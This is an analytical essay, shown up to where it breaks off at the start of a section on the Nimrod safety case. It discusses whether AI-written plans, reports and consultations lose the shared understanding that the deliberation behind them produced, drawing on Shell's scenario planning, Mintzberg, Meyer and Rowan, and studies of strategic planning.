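# Automating plans, reports and consultations that were valuable for the deliberation they forced

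## What a planning or reporting process produces besides its document

Companies, armies, regulators and government departments write many formal documents, such as annual plans, risk assessments, safety reports, draft rules and summaries of public responses to a consultation. Someone usually needs the document itself. A bank wants a business plan before it lends, and a judge who reviews a regulation wants the agency's reasons. But writing the document also takes weeks, during which people collect facts, discover that they disagree, argue, and settle on something. People who study organisations have long suspected that this process is often worth more than the document it produces. They have also suspected that much of the work is done for show. The dispute became practical when large language models, AI systems that generate text, became able to write a passable version of most such documents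 in minutes.

The strongest form of the worry about automation is that a process produces both a document and a change in the people who did the work, and that automation may keep only the document. Through deliberation, which here means weighing reasons and evidence, alone or together, before a decision, people gain some shared understanding, meaning knowledge of the situation, its assumptions and its trade-offs that the people who must act hold in common. If an AI system supplies the document without deliberation, that understanding may never form. Nobody notices, because managers, auditors and regulators inspect documents and have no routine for inspecting what staff know, and because the new document may well be better than the old one. The gap shows only when events depart from the plan and someone has to judge which parts of it still hold, or when an outsider asks why the organisation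 did what it did. The organisation then lacks oversight capacity, the ability of responsible people to notice, explain, question and correct what a system or organisation does.

This argument depends on four conditions. The old process must have taught people something, and what they learned must change what they later do. There must be no substitute for the process, such as a good discussion of the AI's draft. The people who check on the organisation must also be unable to see the difference. Most of the disagreement is about the first condition.

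### Eisenhower's remark

People who think planning matters more than plans tend to quote Dwight Eisenhower: "Plans are worthless, but planning is everything." The Eisenhower Library places the sentence in remarks he made as president to the National Defense Executive Reserve Conference on 14 November 1957. He said he had heard it long ago in the Army. Quote Investigator's *Plans Are Worthless, But Planning Is Everything* (2020) traces it back to a 1950 letter in which Eisenhower credits a "very successful soldier", who has not been identified, with the milder statement that peace-time plans are "of no particular value" but peace-time planning is indispensable. Another common wording, with "useless" and "indispensable", comes from Richard Nixon's *Six Crises* (1962), according to the quotation collection WIST (2010).

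Eisenhower was more careful in the speech than the slogan suggests. *Quote of the day from Ike* (Chemjobber, 2015) reprints the surrounding passage. He said that before the First World War, officers at the staff college at Leavenworth did their exercises on maps of Alsace-Lorraine and Champagne. Reformers thought it silly to train Americans on French ground and brought in maps of places where the Army "just might fight a battle", including Leavenworth itself and Gettysburg. About two years later the Army was fighting in Alsace-Lorraine and Champagne. Eisenhower concluded that an emergency is by definition unexpected, so the plan will not fit it, and the first thing to do is discard the plans and start again. He added that people who have not been planning cannot do that intelligently, so the reason to plan is "to keep yourselves steeped in the character of the problem".

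The story does not test the claim that familiarity with a kind of problem outlasts the details of any one plan. It shows that the reformers guessed wrong about where the fighting would be. It does not show that officers who had planned on Gettysburg fought better in Champagne than officers who had never planned at all. "Worthless" is also too strong. The blogger who reposted Quote Investigator's entry, who had worked for years in both city and military planning, disagreed with it on this point. Armed forces keep contingency plans on file, test them in exercises with allies, and take them out as a crisis approaches, and a clear plan that the participants have agreed on is worth having. If so, a faster and better text is a gain that must be weighed against whatever automation loses.

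### What a process can yield, and what a reader can get from the text

"Planning" covers several products, and they do not all behave alike when a machine writes the document.

| What the process can yield | Can a reader get it from the finished text? |
|---|---|
| Facts | Mostly yes |
| Understanding of the assumptions | In part. The text can list them, but a reader seldom learns which ones people fought over, or how close a rejected option came |
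| Agreement and commitment | No. The text can record that people agreed, but cannot make a reader agree |
| Delay that allows second thoughts | No. It exists only while the work is going on |
| A record | Yes |
| A signal of effort | Only while readers believe that such a text takes effort |
| Legitimacy | Often, for as long as outsiders accept the procedure behind it |

People argue about the row on assumptions, since a long enough document could in principle explain everything. Daft and Lengel (1986) help to show the limits of a document by distinguishing uncertainty, where people lack data, from equivocality, where people have the data but interpret it in conflicting ways. They conclude that managers often have enough data but lack clarity. A report is good at reducing uncertainty, but in their account equivocality calls for richer channels, such as a meeting where people can question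 each other and change their minds. Suppose the sales department reads a plan as a promise of growth and the finance department reads it as a promise of restraint. A fluent paragraph on "disciplined expansion" will satisfy both, and they will discover their disagreement months later. A drafting meeting might have revealed it sooner, though many drafting meetings produce the same kind of ambiguous paragraph.

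A memo can signal that its author worked hard on it, and AI can destroy that signal even for people who do not use AI. Commenting on an essay about AI and writing in the newsletter Hardcore Software, one reader recalled that most of a memo's value came from the effort of writing it, and that colleagues accepted its recommendations because they knew the writer had thought hard. Another preferred to require people to write rather than hope they would read, since a manager can confirm that they have written something. A third sometimes finished a piece convinced of the opposite of its opening premise. These are anecdotes from people who like to write, and another commenter replied that the fault lies with uncritical users, as it does with calculators. Still, the second reader has a good point. Many organisations require a written case precisely because they can observe a memo but not the thinking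 behind it. Once anyone can produce a memo from a prompt, requiring one no longer ensures that its author has thought, and readers cannot tell which authors did the work themselves.

### Memory, and knowing who knows what

Part of what a process produces goes into institutional memory, which is what an organisation can still recall and use through its people, records and routines. Levitt and March (1988) describe a collective memory of lessons that is "often coherent but is sometimes jumbled", and that organisations sometimes lose. The organisation theorists Daft and Weick stress that organisations preserve knowledge, behaviours and mental maps even as individuals come and go. They also grant that organisations have no mechanism apart from individuals for setting goals or perceiving the environment. A filed plan therefore works as memory only if somebody can find it and knows how to read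 it. AI may well make plans easier to find than they have ever been in most departments, because it can search twenty years of reports in a second.

It is less obvious what happens to memory that is spread across a group. The psychologists Wegner, Giuliano and Hertel introduced the idea of a transactive memory system in 1985. *Transactive Memory Systems* (2013) describes such a system as the members' individual memories together with the communication by which the group encodes, stores and retrieves what is spread among them. Wegner first studied pairs, such as couples in which one partner remembers the birthdays and the other the insurance. He later compared these systems with computer networks and named the processes that keep them working: learning who knows what, assigning items to members, and using knowledge of who knows what to plan retrieval. Management researchers applied the idea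 to teams and firms.

Planning also teaches people what their colleagues know. An analyst who calls the warehouse to ask about stock levels may also learn that the night supervisor understands customs delays. The stock figure goes into the plan, but what the analyst learned about the supervisor stays in the analyst's head. If an AI system draws the figure from a database, the plan is the same, but the analyst never makes the call. A directory of expertise can replace part of what is lost, but somebody has to keep it current. People who do not know what their colleagues know tend to pay outsiders for that knowledge or work it out again from scratch.

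Martha Feldman's *Order Without Design* (1989) is the study that bears most directly on unread documents. Feldman, an organisation scholar, followed policy analysts in government bureaucracies who kept painstakingly preparing papers they knew nobody would use. One analyst explained that a paper might come too late or be too weak to use, that whoever requested it might have moved on by then, or that the issue might have disappeared. Feldman's explanation is that the analysts' work is closer to interpretation than to problem solving, so it systematically yields material that is hard to use directly in a decision. In writing a report, the analysts and the offices they deal with work out what an issue is about and which readings of it each office can accept. These interpretations accumulate, and policy makers can draw on them when a related question comes up, perhaps years later and under another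 name.

If Feldman is right, counting how often officials use a report is a poor measure of what the report was for. Her study is qualitative, so it describes a mechanism but doesn't measure the size of its effect. It also doesn't settle what AI would do. The negotiation over interpretations disappears if each office has a model draft its comments and another model reconciles them, but most of what Feldman describes could survive if a model writes the first draft and the offices then fight over it as before. A sceptic can also draw a quite different conclusion from the same observation that skilled people write papers nobody uses.

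### The rival hypothesis: much of it was ceremony

The classic statement of that conclusion is *Institutionalized Organizations*, by the sociologists Meyer and Rowan (1977). They argued that organisations often adopt departments, plans and procedures because society regards them as the mark of a rational, responsible organisation, and not because they coordinate the work, as the usual theory held. Adopting them brings legitimacy, money and better odds of survival whether or not they do any good. Meyer and Rowan give the example of econometric studies, which help to justify a firm's plans to investors and customers "though no one may read, understand, or believe them". After a failure, managers can also use the studies to show that they followed prudent procedures.

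Rules of this sort often clash with practical work, so organisations keep the two apart, which Meyer and Rowan call decoupling. They keep the formal structure for display and settle the real business informally, while everyone politely assumes that things are as they seem. A ceremonial process is one that an organisation keeps up mainly to look rational or legitimate, and that has little effect on what anyone knows or does.

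Feldman and March (1981), in *Information in organizations as signal and symbol*, applied similar reasoning to information itself. (Feldman co-wrote this paper eight years before her book, so the two sides of the dispute share an author.) On a rational account, a decision maker gathers information only when its relevance and reliability justify its cost. Studies of real organisations find that people collect a great deal of information and then ignore it when making decisions, which is hard to reconcile with that account. Eight to Late's *The unspoken life of information in organisations* (2012), a summary of the paper, gives two of the reasons: the incentives to gather information don't match its usefulness, and having a lot of it signals that the decision maker is competent.

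If most corporate plans and compliance reports are filled in by rote, automating them removes no deliberation, because none took place. Staff who spend March copying last year's entries into a risk register and changing the dates are not weighing reasons. On this view, people who mourn the old process have mistaken tedious work for thought. Staff would lose no understanding if a machine filled in the register, and they would have March free for other work. If they spent one afternoon of it arguing about what could actually go wrong, they would deliberate more than the register ever made them.

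The hypothesis deserves as much weight as the worry, and it has similar weaknesses. Meyer and Rowan's paper presents a theory with illustrations. It proposes tests, such as whether banks lend more to firms whose plans come with econometric projections, but reports none, so we can't use it to estimate what share of planning is empty. Meyer and Rowan also decline to say whether decoupled organisations are ineffective overall. They argue that the confidence ceremony generates is "in no way fraudulent", because people who have publicly committed to the structure then work behind the scenes to make things work. A ceremony that teaches nobody anything could therefore still commit people to a result, and automation might remove that commitment too.

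Their theory also supports one part of the case against automation. They expect ceremony to flourish where outsiders find the output hard to judge, as in schools, research units and government bureaucracies. They also expect such organisations to keep inspection to a minimum, helped by accreditors and boards who accept credentials at face value. A loss of real understanding would also go unnoticed there. Outsiders therefore can't easily distinguish the organisations where automation is most likely to be harmless from those where it would do the most damage. To find out which kind an organisation is, an evaluator can ask the people who made its last plan, some months later, what they assumed and why they rejected the alternatives, and check whether any decision changed between the first draft and the last.

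### A break-even calculation

An invented example shows how much hangs on the answer. A company's operations team writes a supply plan every year. Drafting it with AI saves 220 staff hours, which at £60 an hour comes to £13,200. Later in the year a main supplier fails. A team that had argued over the plan would know which parts have a second source and which customers can wait. The team that never debated it has to work this out first and reacts eight days later. Each day costs £20,000, so the delay costs £160,000. If *p* is the chance of such a failure in a given year, automation loses money on average when

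*p* × £160,000 > £13,200, that is, when *p* > 0.0825,

or a little over 8%.

The result depends on the assumption that the old process sped up the response by eight days. If the team used to copy out last year's plan, it would have been just as slow without AI, and automation saves £13,200 however likely the failure. If the old debates sped up the response by two days, £40,000 is at stake and the break-even chance of failure rises to 33%. If they sped it up by less than about two thirds of a day, automation saves money even when the failure is certain. For a manager who thinks the old process was equally likely to have saved eight days or none, the break-even chance is 16.5%.

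The company could also let AI write the plan and keep 40 of the 220 hours for arguing about it. That still saves £10,800. If those 40 hours recover six of the eight days, this mixed arrangement is better than the old process when the chance of failure is below 27%, and better than full automation when that chance is above 2%. Experiments on writing with AI are relevant to whether 40 hours of discussing a finished draft would recover anything like six days.

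If the chance of failure is 10% a year, full automation saves the company £13,200 a year but costs it an average of £16,000 a year in delays, a net loss of £2,800. In nine years out of ten, however, the accounts show only the saving, and the manager who made the change may have moved on before a failure occurs.

### Skill loss and understanding that never formed

The planners in the example are slow because they never worked through this plan and so do not know it. They still have the skill to write a good supply plan by hand. Discussions of AI at work often confuse this lack of knowledge with skill loss, the decline of an ability through disuse. Both can follow from cognitive offloading, which is handing a mental task to a tool instead of doing it oneself, but they differ in timing and remedy.

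Planning skill takes months or years of disuse to fade. An employer can detect the loss by giving the planner any planning problem, and practice on any material restores the skill. A lack of understanding of the case at hand, by contrast, is there from the first day, in a veteran of thirty years as much as in a trainee. The veteran will pass a general test, so only questions about that case will reveal the gap. Practice on other cases gives at most the general familiarity that Eisenhower had in mind. The oil company Shell, whose managers came to describe planning as a form of learning, wanted its executives to understand their own business.

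The two problems can make each other worse. Someone whose skill has faded will learn less from reading an AI's draft, and someone who never works through a case gets no practice. But a firm could keep its planners skilled with quarterly drills and still employ nobody who knows why this year's plan depends on a single supplier.

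## Company planning: Shell's scenarios and later studies

In 1965 the oil company Shell started to run the Unified Planning Machinery (UPM), a computer-driven forecasting system intended to bring discipline to its cash-flow planning. Top executives came to see that many of Shell's commitments ran well beyond the system's six-year horizon, and that it got a lot wrong even within those six years. They shut it down in the early 1970s. *Living in the Futures* (Wilkinson and Kupers, 2013) reports that some people at Shell also thought a model of this kind would suppress discussion when the company needed people to air different views.

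Also in 1965, Jimmy Davidson, who ran economics and planning for Shell's exploration and production division, asked a company veteran named Ted Newland to study the long term. Newland recalled sitting in a cubicle with no real idea what anyone wanted from him. He and a colleague, Henk Alkema, began to write scenarios, which are stories about how the world around a company might develop. By mid-1971 they had sent senior executives their first scenarios on the oil price. Around then Davidson brought in Pierre Wack, a former magazine editor who had headed planning at Shell's French company, to get the executives' attention.

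### Wack's method

Wack (1985) wrote in *Scenarios* that forecasts had worked reasonably well in the stable 1950s and 1960s, but that from the early 1970s forecasters made more errors, occasionally enormous ones. A forecast that is right most years is dangerous because managers lose the habit of questioning it.

His team therefore started from what managers already believed. These beliefs were hard to identify at Shell. The company had two parent companies, two headquarters and a committee of managing directors instead of a chief executive, so it ran on consensus, and managers left much of their view of the future unspoken. Roughly, they assumed that demand for oil was predictable and that their main job was to get the oil to customers cheaply.

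Next the planners separated what they could reason about with some confidence from what they could not. As Burt (2010) summarises it in *Revisiting and extending our understanding of Pierre Wack's the gentle art of re-perceiving*, a plan is only a best guess unless it rests on the more predictable elements of the business environment. In 1971 and 1972 the team considered the interests of the oil-producing countries. If market power passed to these countries, they might well gain more by cutting production than by raising it every year, which Shell's usual outlook assumed they would do.

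Wack at first let his team keep any scenario they could not rule out by logic, but this produced too many to be useful. The early sets contained six or seven. By the mid-1970s three was common, and managers tended to pick the middle one as a best guess, which defeated the purpose. From 1989 the team usually wrote two. The planners attached no probabilities to the scenarios and avoided naming a favourite. They did try to discredit the comfortable assumption that business would continue as usual, and in 1973, months before the oil embargo, they issued scenarios that treated it as implausible.

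The last step was to get managers to think with the stories, and at first the planners failed. The Systems Thinker's *Scenario-Based Planning* reports that managers were sceptical when the planners presented scenarios of disrupted oil supply in 1972. The planners concluded that managers would not take a scenario seriously if it didn't match their existing picture of the world. Wack said the team's real target from then on was this picture, which he called the decision maker's microcosm. Unless they changed it, their scenarios would be "like water on a stone". According to Futures Garden's *Scenario Planning*, he used the term first-generation for scenarios that set out alternative projections and second-generation for those that change how executives see their situation.

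So the planners had to study their own managers as closely as the oil market. Kees van der Heijden, who took over the scenario team in 1988, made long structured interviews part of the practice. Before anyone wrote a scenario, his successor, Joseph Jaworski, spent his first six months interviewing more than 100 executives for three or four hours each about what worried them.

Shell kept using computers after it gave up UPM. A colleague who recalled that Wack "regarded computer modeling as the enemy of thought" often used models to check that a story was consistent. For the 2007 scenarios, the team built a large model of the world energy system. Within a few years, the financial crisis, the American shale-gas boom and Germany's turn away from nuclear power after Fukushima had all happened, and none of them fit the model. But the planners had also used it to trace the effects of a deep recession,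 which strengthened the recession scenarios they presented to the executive committee within days of the collapse of Lehman Brothers. Wilkinson and Kupers conclude that a model is useful as a secondary tool, but that users who rely on it for answers stop noticing changes it cannot represent.

### De Geus and the sixteen-dollar question

Arie de Geus, who directed planning at Shell in the 1980s, turned this practice into a general argument in his 1988 Harvard Business Review article "Planning as Learning". He held that the real purpose of planning is to change decision makers' mental models, and that making plans is secondary. He thought that people learn while reaching a decision, whereas his colleagues thought of a decision as applying what they already knew. In the article's best-known line, quoted in Arthur D. Little's *The Challenges of Profound Change*, he writes that the only competitive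 advantage of the future company will be its managers' ability to learn faster than their competitors.

A third of the companies in the 1970 Fortune 500 had vanished by 1983, and de Geus attributed much of this to their failure to notice changes in the environment. To explain that failure, he drew on the Swedish neurobiologist David Ingvar, who held that the brain constantly imagines possible futures, stores them, and uses them to decide which signals matter. De Geus argued that most companies have worked out only one future, the one in the operating plan, so they overlook whatever doesn't bear on it. Managers who have worked out several, he argued, will recognise more. He applied Ingvar's idea to companies by analogy and offered no separate evidence that it holds for them.

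De Geus did give an example. In 1985, with oil at $28 a barrel and rising, his group gathered the top managers and told them to suppose that it was April 1986 and the price had fallen to $16. It asked them what their government would do, what their competitors would do, and what, if anything, they would do themselves. De Geus recalled that $16 "was the end of the world to oil people", but the managers were not allowed to debate whether it would happen. After the discussions, Shell put 150 engineers to work on a cheaper oil platform. By April 1986 the price was $10. Other companies announced layoffs and tightened central control, while Shell announced two new North Sea fields and gave its operating companies more freedom.

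The managers in this exercise learned by answering the questions, and none of them had to write a plan. The written part was a single paragraph that a language model could produce in seconds, so the design of the exercise matters more here than who or what writes the scenario. De Geus also welcomed computer simulations into the boardroom because they sped up learning. He thought that explaining a mental model to people has little effect and that they need something to play with.

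### How far scenarios explain Shell's success

Most of this history comes from people who worked at Shell. De Geus ran the planning group, Wilkinson spent nearly a decade on the scenario team, and Kupers was a senior executive. Wilkinson and Kupers based their account on interviews with almost every surviving veteran. This makes it more telling that they report "no solid examples" of Shell having anticipated events better than other companies, and that they call the story of the 1970s oil crises a mythology. They think scenarios written for a particular project or country improved decisions, but the global ones helped only indirectly.

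Chance also accounts for some of the apparent foresight. Shell issued six scenarios in January 1973 and two more that autumn, and by 2013 it had completed 34 rounds of global scenarios and updates. With so many scenarios, some will resemble what happens. Others did not, such as the 1977 scenario in which President Carter's moral leadership restores the world's confidence. So people are wrong to cite the oil crisis as proof that the method works. The planners themselves denied that they were forecasters, and one said they were the managers' "personal trainers".

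The 1985 exercise is better evidence because it connects a discussion to a decision. But we don't know what Shell would have done without the meeting, or whether the two new fields depended on the cheaper platform. In the same decade, top management largely ignored the team's scenarios of global economic growth and shifting power. Shell has come close to ending the scenario practice at least three times. De Geus himself wrote in *Strategy Reviews as Learning* that Shell still had a long way to go as a learning organisation. According to strategy+business, most companies that write scenarios find it hard to make real decisions from them.

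The failure of 1972 may be the most useful part of the story, because it counts against the idea that a better text alone would have given Shell's executives a better understanding. Capable analysts gave managers a good document about what was about to happen, and the managers took little notice. The planners have some motive to tell it this way, since it makes them look right and the managers look slow. But this account also requires them to admit that their reports had no effect, and it fits what they did next, which was to spend far more time with managers.

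### Mintzberg against planning

Henry Mintzberg, a management professor at McGill University, doubted the planning process itself, which Shell's planners had trusted even though they doubted the plan. Mintzberg (1994) argues in *The Fall and Rise of Strategic Planning* that strategic planning is analysis, which breaks a goal down into steps, while strategic thinking is synthesis, which combines scattered experience into a view of where the business should go. His example is the Polaroid camera. Edwin Land had taken a photograph one day in 1943 when his daughter, who was three, wanted to know why they had to wait to see it. Within an hour Land had conceived the camera by combining her question with his technical knowledge, a kind of synthesis that planning cycles do not provide for.

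Mintzberg traces the confusion of planning with strategy to three false assumptions. The first is that planners can predict, when almost nobody can forecast major changes such as a new technology. The second is that strategists can work at a distance, using summary figures while other people handle the details. Mintzberg replies that such figures come late and leave out whatever nobody can count, and that effective managers rely heavily on gossip and what they see for themselves. The third, which he considers the most important, is that a formal procedure can produce a strategy. Many strategies instead start by accident, as when a salesperson persuades an unusual customer to buy, colleagues do the same, and the company finds itself in a new market.

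He applied this to computers too. The promise that artificial intelligence would improve on human intuition had "never materialized at the strategy level", he wrote, because formal systems could process information but could not comprehend or synthesise it. That argument is weaker now, because he was writing about expert systems, and a present-day language model can take in interview notes, complaints and rumours, and combine them. His objection to managers' detachment still holds however good the system is, since an executive who reads an excellent synthesis of customer complaints has still not talked to a customer.

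Mintzberg places planning within a "calculating" style of management, in which leaders fix a destination and work out what the group must do to reach it. In a "committing" style, everyone involved helps shape the course. He thinks a calculated strategy has no value until committed people put energy into it.

Mintzberg's alternative gives planners a smaller job that suits AI rather well. He imagines a chief executive asking the planner, after a meeting, to clean up and package the decisions so that everyone can get going. The planner states the strategy clearly, breaks it into programmes, and works out what it means for budgets. Mintzberg calls this strategic programming and thinks it is worth doing when an organisation has a stable environment and many intricate operations to coordinate, such as an airline's schedules. If AI does the programming after people have made the decisions, the company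 keeps most of the deliberation, but some is still at risk. Mintzberg warns that nuance and qualification can get lost when someone turns a broad vision into a target such as a 35% market share, so the people who made the decisions need to check the text for that.

### Prepared minds

In *Tired of strategic planning*, Beinhocker and Kaplan (2002) of the consulting firm McKinsey accepted much of this but still defended the annual planning round. They found that companies seldom make real strategy in it. Business units present "warmed-over updates" of last year's slides and try to avoid embarrassment. One executive compared the process to a tribal ritual with much waving of feathers, which is close to what sociologists mean by a ceremonial process. Beinhocker and Kaplan proposed that companies stop expecting strategies from planning and use it to build "prepared minds", meaning decision makers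 who understand the business, its strategy and the assumptions behind it, and can therefore act quickly when something unexpected happens.

In a second article, *The Real Value of Strategic Planning* (MIT Sloan Management Review, 2003), they wrote that companies should judge a planning process by whether the participants come out better prepared, not by the quality of the written plan. They therefore advised that three to ten people meet for a full day on each major business unit, apart from any discussion of budgets. The heads of the units should prepare the strategy document themselves rather than leave it to staff, and it should go out at least a week beforehand so that participants have time to study it. An executive at the manufacturer Emerson Electric said he had resented the time at first, but that preparing for and holding the meetings taught his team things about the business that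 they would not have learned otherwise.

In one of their cases, an industrial company unexpectedly got the chance to buy two large businesses in Germany, where it had little presence. Its executives had already argued about the German market, so they decided fast and beat a slower rival to the deal. In another, European colleagues at an agrochemical company raised the possibility of a backlash against genetically modified food, and a senior executive who disliked the topic struck it off the agenda. The company had held a discussion, but not one in which people could say unwelcome things, and it was unprepared when the backlash came.

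Beinhocker and Kaplan's research is suggestive at best. They looked at 30 companies, including Enron, some with long records of success and some that had made serious blunders. They interviewed top managers at some and studied others through public information, former executives and earlier work. They then tried out their findings in workshops and discussions with people from about 50 more companies, and added lessons from McKinsey's consulting. They did not measure how prepared anyone was, and they chose their examples knowing how things had turned out. McKinsey also earns money by redesigning planning processes. The same caution applies to critics of planning. A survey of 156 executives, reported in Management Issues' *Strategic planning obstructs decision-making*, found that seven in ten make strategic decisions issue by issue and outside the annual cycle. The consultants behind the survey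 recommended a continuous, issue-by-issue process.

In their 2002 article, Beinhocker and Kaplan advise headquarters not to send out detailed templates, because a strategy review is a chief executive's chance to find out which managers are real strategists and which are "merely good at filling out templates". AI hides this difference, as it does in memos, so the chief executive can now detect it only by questioning managers in person.

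### Position bias in 164 factories

Ketokivi and Castañer come closer than the consultants to measuring how planning affects people's thinking. They studied position bias, the extent to which members of an organisation focus on the immediate goals and priorities of their own position. Companies create this bias deliberately by making one person responsible for quality and another for costs, and the two then disagree about what matters most for the factory. Some of this is healthy, but the factory also needs managers who see how their tasks depend on each other.

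The data come from 164 manufacturing plants in five countries and three industries. In each plant, the researchers asked three middle managers how important various goals were for the organisation. The more the managers' rankings depended on their jobs, the stronger the plant's position bias. The researchers looked at whether this bias was weaker in plants that involved employees in strategic planning, and in plants that told employees the agreed priorities afterwards. They allowed for other ways of bringing departments together, such as cross-departmental committees.

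Two versions of the study disagree on whether participation helps reduce position bias. According to the 2003 working paper, *Planning as an Integrative Device*, the bias is strong and "communication but not involvement reduces it". If this is right, a company could let AI write the plan and explain it well to everybody without losing agreement about goals. But the version published in Administrative Science Quarterly, *Strategic planning as an integrative device* (Ketokivi and Castañer, 2004), found that participation and communication are complements that jointly reduce the bias. Castañer (2011), in *How should a strategic planning process be managed*, and later researchers who build on the result describe it in the same way.

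The published article should take precedence, as the authors' final analysis. The two statements are also less far apart than they look. To say that two things are complements is to say that each works better when the other is present. One can write the level of bias as

bias = *a* − *c*·C − *p*·P − *j*·(C × P),

where C is communication, P is participation and *j* is the extra reduction that comes from having both. Complementarity means that *j* is above zero. Take some invented scores. Bias is 10 in a plant that does neither, still 10 with participation alone, 9 with communication alone and 6 with both. Averaged over plants that do and don't involve their managers, communication lowers bias by 2.5 points. Participation lowers it by an average of 1.5, all of it in the plants that also communicate. A researcher who looks for a separate effect of each could detect the first and miss the second.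 This may or may not be what changed between the two versions, but it shows how one set of plants could yield both.

The study does not support the claim that good communication is enough for AI-written plans, but it doesn't refute it either, because complementarity leaves open how much communication achieves alone. According to Castañer, participation and communication work together because taking part gives managers a wider view of how tasks depend on one another, and because those who took part see top management's later communication of the strategy as recognition of their contribution, "a kind of quid pro quo", even if the strategy is not the one they argued for. Communication cannot work this way for people who contributed nothing, however clear it is.

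The researchers measured only agreement about priorities, which is one part of shared understanding. Three managers could all put delivery times first without knowing why the company had chosen them over cost. The plants were also not part of an experiment, so the causation could run the other way, with managers who already agree being easier to invite to a planning meeting.

### A plan from headquarters and two kinds of reader

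Surveys show whether participation goes with agreement but reveal little about the process that connects them. Jarzabkowski and Balogun (2009), in *The Practice and Process of Delivering Integration through Strategic Planning*, studied that process at "Brandco", their name for a large maker of consumer goods. In 2004 Brandco set up a European marketing team to write a common strategy for one of its brands, and the national offices were to carry out that strategy. The researchers did 30 interviews of about an hour each between March 2004 and January 2005 and collected the planning documents.

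The new process involved plenty of communication, and national managers formally took part by presenting their key issues at regular meetings. But the central team increasingly used these meetings to hand down its own answers. One member said that the countries should simply be "sticking in what we are saying" when they filled out their templates. The large markets, such as Britain, Germany and France, had long experience of planning and brought in much of the revenue, yet their managers felt excluded even though they attended. A British manager complained that everyone had listened to a slide show in silence and that "nobody owns that then".

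The large markets resisted. The British team insisted on its own campaign and appealed to its country president, who also sponsored the central team. From October the two sides negotiated, and divided the plan into red parts that every country had to follow, green parts that each could decide for itself, and amber parts open to discussion. The central team kept control of around 90 to 95% of the plan. Yet the large markets now accepted a common strategy that they had opposed in the summer, and a German manager said that after the arguments everybody had to pull in the same direction. The process took a long time, much of it spent arguing over a small part of the text.

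Managers in the smaller markets of the Nordic countries, Spain and Central Europe welcomed the same handed-down plan. They had little planning experience and few resources, and they were pleased to get market research and campaigns they could never have produced. Some wanted the centre to take more control. A document written elsewhere and properly explained was enough for these managers, and an AI system that gave a small unit the same kind of help would probably be just as popular.

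But accepting a plan does not mean understanding it. A manager from the Nordic region said that people there were used to filling in templates but "not so used to kind of understand why". The large markets also gave up developing campaigns in the settlement, and their brand managers now adapted other people's. Jarzabkowski and Balogun studied a single company, and they looked at whether its units came to pursue a common strategy without testing what anyone knew about it. Still, their case suggests that headquarters cannot tell from attendance whether people are participating, and that the units most content with a ready-made plan may be the least able to criticise it.

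Large companies had already moved some way from having specialists write plans for everyone else. The strategy scholar Robert Grant studied the major oil companies in 2003. *Strategic Planning Research* (Wolf and Floyd, 2013) summarises his finding that corporate planning departments had largely stopped doing the planning and instead helped the business units to do it, by passing information around the company, providing technical and administrative support and acting as internal consultants. The process had become more formal in some respects, such as connecting a general direction to concrete action, and less formal in others, to leave room for open discussion. If these companies now ask AI to write the plans, they will in one sense return to having a specialist write them, though a much better one than before.

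### Whether planning pays

Since the 1980s researchers have mostly asked the cruder question of whether organisations that plan more also perform better. On average, they perform somewhat better. *Does Strategic Planning Improve Organizational Performance?* (George, Walker and Monster, 2019) pooled 87 correlations from 31 studies of companies and public bodies and found an average correlation of 0.229, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.186 to 0.271. Differences in planning are therefore associated with about 5% of the variation in performance. If both measures follow a normal distribution, 57 of every 100 organisations in the top half for planning are also in the top half for performance, compared with 50 by chance. *Meta-analysis of the corporate planning–organizational performance relationship* (Hamann, Halw and Guenther, 2022) combined 183 samples and also found a positive relationship,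 which TU Dresden's *Does corporate planning pay off* (2023) describes as stable over time and stronger for manufacturers than for other firms.

George and his colleagues also compared kinds of planning. The link with performance was strongest for formal planning, in which the organisation follows a systematic procedure with analyses, goals and plans. It was almost as strong for comprehensive planning, in which people consider many options before they choose, but significantly weaker for participatory planning. This gives some support to the view that the value lies in the documents rather than in taking part. However, only seven of the articles looked at participation, and there is contrary evidence. Wooldridge and Floyd (1990) found that companies did better when middle managers took part in forming strategy, even when the managers did not end up in agreement.

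The size of the correlation also depends on who reports the performance. In many studies the same person fills in one questionnaire about both planning and results, and a manager who feels good about the company will rate both highly. In George and colleagues' statistical model, the expected effect for formal planning in private American firms was 0.417 when both measures came from one source and performance was judged by whether the organisation met its goals. With performance data from a second source it dropped to 0.253, and for participatory planning it dropped further, to 0.124. Journals may also have preferred positive results. One standard test for this showed no sign of it, but another indicated a serious problem.

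Even a perfect correlation would leave the direction of cause unclear. Profitable firms can afford planning departments, and well-run firms may both plan carefully and make money. A more basic problem for this report is that people wrote the plans in all of these organisations, so those that planned more had better documents, more analysis and more argument among managers. The studies provide no way to separate the effects of the three. AI lets a company keep the document and drop the argument, and the correlation of 0.229 cannot be used to estimate how much of any benefit would remain.

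*The Role of Information or The Information from Roles* (2021), an analysis of 60 studies, examines how letting managers take part in setting budgets and measuring their performance against strategy help individual managers do better work. It found that managers do better partly because of role clarity, meaning they know what their job requires. A clear AI-written text might provide that clarity too. But it could tell the purchasing manager exactly what to buy without her learning which of the plan's assumptions would have to fail before she should stop buying it.

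### What a test of AI-written plans would have to measure

The evidence on company planning gives some reason to expect a loss when AI writes the plan. The risk looks small where AI writes up decisions that managers have already argued through, which Mintzberg calls strategic programming. It looks larger where the head of a business unit asks for a draft before thinking about the business and then presents it at the annual review. AI could also improve deliberation. It can quickly write a dozen versions of the sixteen-dollar question, and it can collect objections from three hundred middle managers where a planning department might have consulted thirty. But if Castañer is right about recognition, those managers would feel that they had taken part only if they believed that somebody with authority had read what they wrote.

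A company with many similar units could test whether managers lose understanding when AI writes their plans by assigning the units at random to three groups. In the first, managers write the plan themselves. In the second, AI writes it and headquarters explains it. In the third, AI writes a draft and the managers spend a day looking for flaws in it. Three months later, researchers would ask each unit's managers separately to rank the unit's goals, as Ketokivi and Castañer did, and to say what the plan assumes and which alternatives were rejected. The researchers would then present a surprise, such as a lost supplier or a sudden fall in prices, and time how long the managers take to work out which parts of the plan still stand. To measure commitment, they could check whether managers had moved any of their unit's money or staff to carry out the plan.

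The comparison would need to account for the hours each group spends. If managers who write their own plan spend 200 hours on it and those who receive an explanation spend two, the first group will almost certainly know more, but the company will have learned only that more time helps. A fourth group could get the AI-written plan and spend the hours saved with customers and suppliers, where Mintzberg thought strategists should have been spending their time.

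## The Nimrod safety case: a precedent from outsourcing

Long before language models, an organisation could get a document without doing the work by paying someone else to write it. Britain's Ministry of Defence did this with the safety case for the Nimrod, a Royal Air Force (RAF) reconnaissance aircraft. After one of the aircraft exploded in flight, the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave led an independent inquiry. His report, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), examined who had written the safety case, who had read it and what they had understood.

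### What a safety case is for

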